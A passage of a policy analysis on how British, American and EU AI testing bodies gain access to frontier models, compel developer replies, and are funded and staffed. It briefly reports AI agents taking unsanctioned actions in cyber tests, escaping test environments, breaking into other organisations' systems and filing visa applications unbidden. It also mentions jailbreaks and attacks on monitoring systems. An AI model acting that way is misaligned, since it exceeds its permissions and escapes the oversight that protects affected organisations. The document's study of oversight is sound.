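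Ten days after the White House published the order, the government directed Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its newest models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the directive applied inside and outside the United States, even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended access for every customer to avoid the difficulties of complying. One reason for the directive was a disputed jailbreak that adversaries might exploit. Such a rule keeps a dangerous model away from foreign attackers, but on its face it also excludes foreign officials who might check how dangerous the model is.

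The government later lifted part of the restrictions. In July, Oxford researchers cited the episode when they warned Parliament that Britain could not rely on access to the most advanced AI (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*).

In late June the administration also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. By August the White House was reportedly approving the lists of organisations that got early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The White House described participation as voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access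 to frontier AI*.

On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only, and the British institute had not tested it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing of one of its models. Anthropic had announced that the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Anthropic reportedly gave the institute no explanation. The decision caused concern in the institute and elsewhere in the British government, according to the Financial Times account summarised by Ticong (2026) in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

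OpenAI, by contrast, let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before public release at around the same time. A Cabinet Office spokesperson cited that test when reporters asked about Mythos 5.1, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, cited it in a September letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee. De Zoete wrote that no organisation outside the United States had received Mythos 5.1 and that the institute still had "long-standing arrangements" with the major developers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

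On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard. But ministers never publicly confirmed that the institute had lost access beyond Mythos 5.1. A senior American official told Politico that the US wanted to secure its own systems first, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

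That claim is hard to reconcile with the British test of GPT-6 Astra. American testers may have finished with the model before the British began, in which case OpenAI followed the policy. Or the policy may have been newer or looser than the official suggested. Nobody has published the date of the request, so the test isn't good evidence that OpenAI defied the White House.

The dispute eased in October. On the 11th, The Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request, so American developers could again share models with Britain before release (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. He credited several weeks of talks, including a gathering of AI developers that the King had hosted in Scotland (The Tribune, *Build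 machines that serve us*).

### What the reversal restored

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute got its access back after 17 days, which is the time between Politico's report and The Telegraph's. Anthropic's strongest model, Mythos 5.1, had already been out for more than three weeks when Politico's report appeared, so the gap for that model was at least 40 days. It may have been longer, because Narayan named only one model in his announcement, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. The public record does not show whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

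The evidence for OpenAI is better. The institute tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November, so OpenAI, at least, was sharing new models again within weeks.

The reversal also allowed the developers to share but did not require them to. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan, pressed on how long the arrangement would last, said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The president could make the withdrawn request again, and after the June directive a developer had good reason to treat a White House request as more than a suggestion.

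Even a short delay can cut into British pre-deployment testing, or end it without anyone formally abolishing it. Suppose a developer gives a model to the American government 30 days before launch, as the executive order envisages, and British testers have to wait until the American review ends. A three-week review would leave the British nine days, and a 30-day review would leave them no time before launch.

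How much they lose then depends on how the model is released. If it goes on public sale, staff can at least test it as ordinary customers. Staff cannot test it if it goes only to selected American organisations, as Mythos 5.1 did.

The arrangements since then have stayed voluntary. In October the White House and some leading developers published a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a path towards self-regulation. In November the Commons committee warned that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor any action when government and company assessments differ. The second gap matters as much as the first for a counter-case, because an institute with perfect access could conclude that a model is unsafe and the developer could still release it.

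### Does the need for access soften the findings?

An institute that publishes a damaging counter-case risks losing access to the next model, even if nobody threatens to withdraw it. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will want to keep working with them, Jefferson Public Radio reports. METR is a private body, but a government institute without a right of access depends on the same goodwill. De Zoete wrote in the letter that "trusted relationships" had enabled the institute's tests, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

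The pressure can affect a director who cares only about safety. Suppose an institute's private reports get a developer to fix ten serious faults a year, and its director thinks publishing a counter-case would carry a 30% chance of losing a year's access. On average, publishing would then leave three serious faults unfound. If the developer can ignore the counter-case, and publishing has only a 5% chance of stopping or changing the release, the director may reasonably keep quiet and go on getting faults fixed. If a regulator were ready to act on the argument, that chance might be 50%, and the same director might publish.

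Developers that shut testers out also lose skilled people who find faults for free before criminals find them. In 2025, OpenAI fixed two serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent that the American centre had found. A company that ended the arrangement out of pique would hurt its own product, so the 30% in the example may be too high.

Developers also gain credibility from testing, but this depends partly on the tester's willingness to criticise. A favourable result tells a bank deciding whether to use a model very little if the institute never publishes unfavourable ones. In theory, the credibility that testing gives could make it hard to refuse. If companies with safe models welcome testing, customers will start to wonder about a company that declines, and that company will have to submit its model to avoid suspicion.

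In practice, this works only if customers can tell why a model went untested. The White House's request gave any American developer an innocent explanation for not having a model tested. Outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic was avoiding scrutiny of Mythos 5.1 or doing what its government wanted. Developers can also get credibility from METR or the American centre, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the British institute faces growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits. A company that finds one tester too harsh can choose another. The California panel suggested that state officials consider assigning evaluations to auditors, which would remove that choice.

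Events in summer 2026 offer a rough test of whether developers punish criticism. In late July the institute ran agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through 122 cyber tests and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. It found no resulting real-world harm but named both models when it published the results in August. Within weeks Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without British testing, which on its own looks like retaliation.

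Anthropic probably didn't withhold Mythos 5.1 from the institute in retaliation for its report. The same report had embarrassed OpenAI, which still let the institute test GPT-6 Astra at about the same time. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from every organisation outside the United States, not only the institute, and had already admitted that its agents had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. American policy explains the decision better than retaliation does, but the evidence is thin because it covers only two companies and one report.

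The institute's behaviour afterwards is more encouraging. It still published on both companies' models in the months when its access was most in doubt, releasing its critical findings on GPT-6 Astra in September and its inquiry into Mythos 5 in October. OpenAI then let it test GPT-6.2 Astra, and the institute published that result too.

So there is little sign that the British institute has softened its measurements to please developers. The pressure to keep access may have more effect on how it uses the results. Its 2025 trends report withheld the name of the system whose safeguards failed in ten minutes, and it has never said that a developer should not have released a model. Its limited mandate could explain both choices, even if it has no fear of losing access. The American centre's focus on downloadable Chinese models is also consistent with an incentive to keep access, although its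 instructions explain that focus at least as well.

Softening would also be hard to detect, because it could happen before anyone drafted a report. Staff who expect trouble may pick a less awkward test, or stop at a worrying score instead of spending another month finding out whether it matters in real use. Comparing drafts from before and after a developer commented would show any changes to the wording, but someone would have to ask the staff to learn about tests that nobody proposed.

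## Can an institute compel a developer to answer or to act?

Even an institute that never softened a finding might have no effect on the developer. Its staff could use four powers to build a case that a model is unsafe and influence the developer: to obtain access to the model and its documents, to publish what they find, to require a reply, and to stop or restrict a release. A government can grant any of these without the others. Tax inspectors, for example, can demand a company's records but usually can't publish them.

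Neither the British institute nor the American centre has a legal right to see a model, get an answer from its developer or delay its release. Both can publish, but only as parts of government departments and within any terms they have agreed with developers.

### Britain's unkept promise

The British institute can't compel companies to share models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri say changing this would take legislation. The government once seemed ready to legislate. Before the institute changed its name in February 2025, ministers told a Commons committee that they would shortly consult on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. They also promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, but the aim was to strengthen its "voluntary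 collaboration role". That might have made the institute harder to abolish, but it would still have relied on companies to share models voluntarily.

Ministers then stopped repeating the promise. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the technology secretary planned to give the institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, did not say yes or no, but answered that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems "at the point of use". That October a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute's role would grow to include binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government, did not say yes or no either. She gave much the same answer as Clark and added that data protection, competition and equality law already apply to AI.

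Under regulation at the point of use, a financial regulator, for example, supervises how banks use a model. This works well enough for banks, but a counter-case often concerns a user whom nobody supervises, such as a criminal who wants help attacking a hospital. The obvious time to prevent such misuse is before the developer releases the model.

Existing regulators can occasionally take drastic action against a developer. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there for about a month. But the authority was mainly concerned with privacy and the protection of children, and it had no power to judge whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

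Pressure on the British government grew in autumn 2026, after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later that month, the minister wrote to a different committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

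At his party's conference he was less open to the idea. He said he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", because copyright law already made it illegal to develop a leading language model in Britain. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought this overstated the position. Copyright owners can sue a developer that trains on unlicensed material, but the law doesn't forbid training as such. Copyright law also doesn't address whether a model trained abroad is safe to sell in Britain.

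In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech given on 12 October, the minister, Narayan (2026), promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Narayan also recalled that early laws to protect child mill workers achieved little until 1833, when Parliament created four factory inspectors to enforce them. This example doesn't support the present arrangement, because the 1833 law let the inspectors enter the mills and question the people inside, whereas the AI Security Institute has over a hundred technical experts but no right to enter any premises.

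Narayan also told developers not to release a system if they couldn't control its risks. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. However, the government planned to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Polo warned that the reporting duty might fall only on the victims, the operators of essential services, and not on AI companies. Critics would then learn that a model had damaged a water company, for example, but not how often its developer had already seen the same behaviour.

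In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from the institute. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the regulator could pause risky training, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A major change in a system's abilities or safeguards would trigger a new assessment.

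This plan would add most of what is missing from the British institute's published work. Ministers would decide how much risk the public should accept, a limit the institute has never stated. The developer would have to produce something like a safety case, the institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would decide.

The government has not adopted the plan. According to 10 Downing Street, the Prime Minister called on 30 November for an international agreement that would let independent experts check how developers manage risks. At home, he only asked companies to cooperate.

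A private member's bill that Alex Sobel MP introduced in September would go further than the committee by banning "artificial superintelligence". Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes its definition, which covers systems that can seriously damage national security because they can neutralise or circumvent human authorities. Someone using that law against a model would have to prove it had such an extreme ability, so evidence that a chatbot gives hacking tips after six hours of attacks wouldn't be enough.

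### What the European Union can demand

The EU's AI Office comes closest to having all four powers. The AI Act formally gives them to the European Commission, which exercises them through the Office. The powers cover general-purpose models on the European market. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such a risk.

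An investigation would normally begin with documents. Under Article 91, the Commission can request the records that a developer must keep about its model, and any other information it needs to check that the developer is obeying the Act. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline. For a model with systemic risk, the records include test results and a description of any red-team work. The British institute can get these only if the developer agrees to share them.

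Article 92 allows the Office to test the model itself if the documents aren't enough or if it is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request that a developer reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and well-supported concern. Before the Commission makes a request, the Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer binding.

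Although these are called requests, a developer that refuses to hand over documents, give access or take the measures can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

This procedure has a formal place for a counter-case. Article 90 allows a panel of independent scientists to send the Office a "qualified alert" when they suspect a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. They must give the facts and their reasons, which comes close to the structured argument a counter-case requires. The Commission may then investigate but doesn't have to, and the scientists have no right to a public answer.

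Developers have had duties under this part of the Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. As of early December 2026, no clear public record shows that the Commission has used Articles 91 to 93 against a named developer. This is weak evidence about the value of those powers, because a request for documents may stay confidential and a developer may cooperate early to avoid one.

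The powers have two large gaps. Developers don't need the Office's permission to release a model, so the Office may not start investigating until the model is in use. The powers also depend on a model being on the European market, so they may not cover one that a company uses only internally, or one like Mythos 5.1 that it offers only to American organisations.

### Requests and promises in Washington

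No American law gives the centre anything similar, and President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 didn't change that. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that, under the order, national security officials design a classified test of models' cyber abilities, and a model that meets the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days' access before selected "trusted partners" get the model. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

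The administration finished the detailed testing framework by the beginning of August but didn't publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review or disclose who had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and had found the process "productive", but outsiders couldn't tell from this whether Astra had done well.

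The secrecy makes it difficult for outsiders to use the framework in a counter-case, because they can't show that a model exceeds a threshold they have never seen. Some secrecy is reasonable, since attackers might learn from a detailed cyber test. But the government could publish the rules on who takes part and what happens after a bad result without publishing the test questions.

The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. That description conflicts with the text of the order but fits some of what happened in the summer, when the White House asked OpenAI to limit a release and reportedly approved lists of early users. If Conner is right, the American government can restrict a release in practice without setting a legal standard for developers to meet or giving the public its reasons.

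On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company would monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an external auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the whole process. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. For now the accord is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

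In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they would aim to have their board committees review compliance by the end of January. An auditor with good access could find faults that no government tester has seen. But the auditors report to the board committee, and none of the four layers gives the American centre a copy of their reports or requires a company to answer anyone outside the company.

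In October, after one of Anthropic's test models submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told all AI companies to report such incidents and fix the cause. It called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described the demand as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over developers. The directive specified no penalty for companies that failed to comply, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

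A company would still be unwise to ignore the force. According to Republic World's *Trump Announces Creation of Super Intelligence Force*, it reports directly to the president and his chief of staff, and one of its four leaders is Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC has the legal powers that the American centre lacks.

### Powers in other hands

The FTC protects consumers and competition. According to CBS News, it confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

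The FTC's legal question is whether a company has treated consumers unfairly or deceived them, not whether its model is safe enough, though the two can overlap. Suppose a developer advertises that its safeguards stop its model from giving dangerous help with cyberattacks, and government testers bypass them in an afternoon. The FTC might be able to argue that the advertisement was deceptive, using the testers' report as evidence and the company's internal emails to show what it knew. A developer that made no such promise would be harder to pursue, so companies have a reason to promise less.

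The federal government also cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models in June. It acted partly on a finding, the disputed jailbreak, but didn't publish an argument against the models that Anthropic or anyone else could answer. So a government can stop a model without making a public argument against it, though it is then much harder to tell whether the government was right.

Some American states impose their own duties on developers. Tam notes in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Published frameworks are especially useful to critics, who can judge a model against limits its developer chose.

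| Body | Obtain access | Publish | Require a reply | Stop or restrict a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | By agreement only | Yes, as part of a department | No | No |
| American centre | By agreement only | Yes, as part of a department | No | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes, for models on the European market | Yes, but it must protect trade secrets | Yes, to requests for information | Yes, through the Commission |
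| Federal Trade Commission | Yes, to documents and witnesses | Yes, within limits | Yes, in an investigation | Possibly, if a company has broken consumer law |

### The bills in Congress

Three proposals in Congress would add to these powers. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. The proposals differ over who does the testing and who has to prove what.

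Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The developer would then bear the burden of proof, and a single good defeater might hold up a release. Independent verification organisations would do the testing, so a government institute would mostly review evidence produced by others.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards. An official who wanted to block a model under the Act would presumably need something close to a full counter-case, arguing each time both that the model is dangerous and that the danger is too great.

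The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would give government testers the largest role. They would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release. The American centre could also require a company to limit how fast its models' abilities grow and to keep people overseeing the work. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow the centre to ban fully automated AI research, the danger the British institute's directors described in their November letter.

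The draft's main weakness is its timetable. Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost at once, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. For more than a year, officials might therefore be able to stop a model without having a right to the evidence that would justify stopping it.

None of the three is likely to pass easily. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. Wiblin thinks they can probably win over the four Republican senators needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans. Wiblin expects narrower measures, such as reporting incidents to Congress, to have a better chance.

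### Would a duty to reply be enough?

The power to stop releases is the hardest to get through a legislature, so it matters how much an institute could do without it. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, has worked without such a power for decades. It can subpoena evidence and witnesses and publishes its conclusions, but it can't write safety rules, ground an aircraft or fine an airline.

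Congress gave the board's recommendations weight by requiring a written answer. The secretary has 90 days to respond to a recommendation to the Transportation Department. The answer must state whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and give reasons for any refusal. The public can read both the recommendation and the reply.

This doesn't guarantee quick action. After TWA Flight 800 exploded in July 1996, killing 230 people, the board urged the Federal Aviation Administration, which is part of the department, to reduce the explosive vapour in aircraft fuel tanks. The agency didn't issue its final rule until 2008. Throughout those years, though, anyone could see what the board had recommended and how the agency justified the delay.

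The comparison is limited because the duty falls on the Transportation Department, which has the power to change the rules, and not on Boeing or an airline. If Congress copied the arrangement for AI, there would be no regulator yet to receive the American centre's counter-case. In Britain the natural recipient would be a minister, who would have to admit in writing that the government had no power to act. The embarrassment might speed up legislation, but it wouldn't affect the model in question.

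British coroners offer a closer model, because they can require a reply from a private company. A coroner who believes that a person or organisation could prevent future deaths must write to them. The recipient has 56 days to set out what it will do and when, or explain why it will do nothing. But the law sets no penalty for ignoring the letter, and many recipients have answered late or not at all.

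A duty on AI developers to answer would therefore need a penalty and a much shorter deadline than either of these. Suppose a developer hands over a model 30 days before launch and the institute takes 15 days to write its counter-case. If the developer had seven days to reply, its answer would arrive about a week before launch, leaving a little time for argument. If it had 90 days, the answer could arrive two and a half months after launch, when the company might already be selling its next model.

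The law would also have to specify what counts as a reply. Otherwise a developer could comply by writing that it takes safety seriously and has robust safeguards. OpenAI voluntarily answered the GPT-6.2 Astra result by saying that the released version had stricter safeguards, which was relevant, but readers had to take this on trust. A proper duty would require a developer to accept or dispute each step of the argument and supply its evidence, such as results from the same test on the released version.

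Such a reply would be useful even if it changed nothing by itself. In the invented example of a bypass that takes 10 hours, the institute couldn't finish its counter-case because it didn't know how fast the developer repaired faults. If the developer had been required to reply, it would have had to produce its repair records or openly refuse. A bank choosing a model could compare the counter-case with the reply, and a court or the FTC could later hold the developer to what it had written.

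A duty to answer would help least where a release is irreversible. A developer could publish a model's weights on the day it received the institute's case that the model is unsafe, then send a thoughtful reply the following week. One remedy would be a short standstill that bars release until the developer has answered. This would be much weaker than a veto, because the developer could end the delay at any time by replying properly. But officials would need some way to reject an empty reply, and the power to reject replies indefinitely would amount to a veto.

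### The case for compulsion, and the case against

The best argument for a right of access is that it would make criticizing a developer less risky. The director in the earlier example kept quiet for fear of losing a year's access. If the law guaranteed that access, speaking up would probably be worthwhile even with a 5% chance of changing a release. Private evaluators have the same problem, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between them and the companies they assess.

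Voluntary access also fails where it is needed most, because a careless developer can decline. In 2024, MPs on a Commons committee suggested a milder remedy, urging the next government to name any developer that didn't submit its models for testing (Wired-Gov). Ministers could do this without a new law, but it would work only against companies that mind the publicity, and it would be unfair to a company whose own government had told it to wait.

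Supporters of compulsory powers disagree about who should hold them. ControlAI, a campaign group that drafted Sobel's bill, has proposed making the British institute itself a regulator that can enforce safety standards. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a paper published by GovAI, proposes a flexible regulator that would oversee the most advanced AI development using general principles instead of detailed rules.

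The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* opposes turning the UK's AI safety institute into a regulator, arguing that this would threaten its status as a trusted technical body. The paper favours an independent body, outside a ministry, with no regulatory role. The fear is that developers would share less with a regulator. At present, an engineer at an AI company can phone government testers about an odd result. If the testers could fine the company, its lawyers would want to approve the call, and the testers might get only what the law required.

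There is no good test of this for AI, but aviation suggests that the fear is reasonable. American pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the aviation regulator, so since 1976 they have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names before passing on the lessons. The regulator pays for the scheme and has kept its own powers, but a different body collects the sensitive information.

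The Commons committee's plan for a separate regulator follows the same logic, but it would also need rules on what the institute can share. Developers would treat the two organisations as one if the regulator could read everything the institute learned in confidence. But if the institute shared nothing, the regulator might approve a model that the institute knew was dangerous. One sensible compromise would keep informal conversations private but let the institute pass on any result that met a danger threshold published in advance.

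Another objection is that the tests aren't good enough to support a ban. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results apply outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said of testing more complex AI systems, "It's a mess." A regulator that relied on such tests might block a useful model by mistake or, just as badly, approve a dangerous one and give its developer an official excuse.

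This is a strong argument against an automatic ban on any model that fails a test, but a much weaker one against the other powers. If tests are unreliable, evaluators need more access and time, and developers' answers become more valuable because they may expose mistakes in the test. A developer that has to answer a wrong counter-case must do some work and perhaps face some bad publicity, but it could lose a product to a wrong ban.

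The most awkward objection for Britain is that a right of access may achieve little against companies based elsewhere. The committee notes that most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law. Parliament could forbid a company to sell an untested model in Britain, and a large company might well submit to testing to keep its British customers. But if the American government ordered it not to share the model, the company would probably obey and leave the British market. Parliament would have even less leverage over a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic hadn't offered to British customers. Partly for this reason, the committee wants ministers to make access to models one of their aims for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

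## Do the institutes have the staff, money and time?

Compulsory powers would give an institute more work. If a law made every developer hand over its safety case, the institute would have to read them all, test the claims and check the replies. The British institute could take on far more of this work than the American centre.

### Budgets

The American centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what the British institute gets, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026). FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* gives the same figure for the American centre and adds that it received the same amount in each of the two previous years. DSIT (2025) planned £66 million for the British institute in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. At $1.34 to the pound, roughly the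 rate in May 2026, £60 million is about $80 million, or eight times the American figure.

DSIT described its plan as enough to "maintain current operations". It may not be enough even for that, because if prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million will buy about 6% less in 2029/30 than in 2026/27.

The October 2026 Budget added £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If spread over three years, this would raise the institute's budget to £100 million a year. But LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* reports that the Treasury said the money was for developing standards, so it may not pay for many more testers. Standards could still help critics by giving them a published limit to judge a model against.

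A US House bill would establish the centre in law and give it $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. He proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need. The current $10 million probably understates the centre's resources, since staff from other agencies can take part in its tests and presumably stay on those agencies' payrolls.

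Both budgets are tiny compared with the industry's. A member of the House of Lords put the leading companies' spending on AI at about £500 billion this year, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. At that rate, the companies spend the British institute's annual budget in about an hour. Most of that money presumably goes on chips and buildings, though, and an institute doesn't need to build a model to find faults in it.

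### Staff and computing

The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, up from just over 30 in May 2024. The American centre doesn't appear to publish a headcount. If each employee cost $300,000 a year including overheads (a guess), $10 million would pay for 33 people and nothing else.

Both bodies struggle to recruit. Staff at the British institute, apart from senior leaders, can earn at most £145,000, and The New York Times reports that many turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that American testers could easily earn more in the private sector, and he wants people to come for "tours of duty". That is a sensible way to get good people, but they will leave. A dispute over how quickly a developer repairs faults might last a year, and by then the tester who found the original fault may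 have gone back to industry, perhaps to the same developer.

The American centre has had trouble keeping its directors. One lost the job within days in April 2026, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The head of NIST has since run the centre alongside his main job. In October Reuters, citing the news website The Information, reported that the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. The Associated Press mentions other departures but doesn't say how many.

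There is no good public count of departures from the British institute, but it has had upheaval too. Adam Beaumont was interim director in May 2026, and Henry de Zoete was in charge by September. In between, a new government decided to break up the institute's parent department. A minister told the Lords in July that the institute would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, but its website still listed the old department in October. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the Lords, warned that such reorganisations take 12 months, or about three generations of the most advanced models.

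The British institute also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, according to its website. This helps mainly with research and with models that staff can download. A closed model normally runs on its developer's servers, where the cost depends on how many tokens (short pieces of text) it takes in and produces.

That cost can be high. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* describes the institute's study of how results change with the token budget. Models solved about 8% of the cyber tasks only when testers allowed more than 10 million tokens. On a simulated attack that takes a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million. As a rough rule, a model needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. MLex's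 *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive."

If a week-long task used three billion tokens at an invented price of $2 per million, one attempt would cost $6,000. Ten attempts at each of 20 such tasks would cost $1.2 million, which is 12% of the American centre's annual budget and 1.5% of the British institute's.

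Showing that a model is safe usually costs more than showing that it is unsafe. Testers can stop as soon as a model completes a dangerous task, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed the British institute's hardest cyber test for about $50. To conclude that a model can't do something, they have to keep testing it through repeated failures until they run out of money or decide to stop.

### The work in a counter-case

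In the invented example of the chatbot with a 10-hour bypass, five testers spent 50 hours in total finding the fault, and the repeat test would take them another 500. Those 550 hours are about 14 weeks of work for one person at 40 hours a week. The other figures in this table are guesses.

| Work | Weeks for one person | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, including the repeat test | 14 | Both institutes do this often and well |
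| Judgements by biology or cyber experts | 4 | Both are strong on cyber, the British institute also on biology |
| Statistics | 2 | The British institute is strong |
| Writing the argument and challenging it internally | 4 | The British institute has written safety cases for imaginary systems |
| Checking the developer's reply | 3 | Rarely visible |

The total is 27 weeks of staff time. If a member of staff costs £200,000 a year and works 45 weeks, the counter-case costs about £120,000, or 0.2% of the British institute's budget. If a member of staff at the American centre costs $300,000 a year, the counter-case would cost $180,000, a little under 2% of the centre's budget. A case about biological weapons might need laboratory trials with volunteers and cost many times more. But lack of money doesn't explain why neither institute appears to have published even a cheap counter-case.

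The institutes do more testing than anything else. According to Hansard, the British institute had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, or roughly one every three weeks. Raconteur also credits it with 1.8 million attempts to make 22 anonymised models misbehave, of which about one in 29 succeeded. These numbers match a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran in 2025 with the institute's support, so outsiders probably made most of the attempts. In July 2026 the institute described attacks by its own staff on the monitoring systems that AI companies use internally, which ordinary customers could not test.

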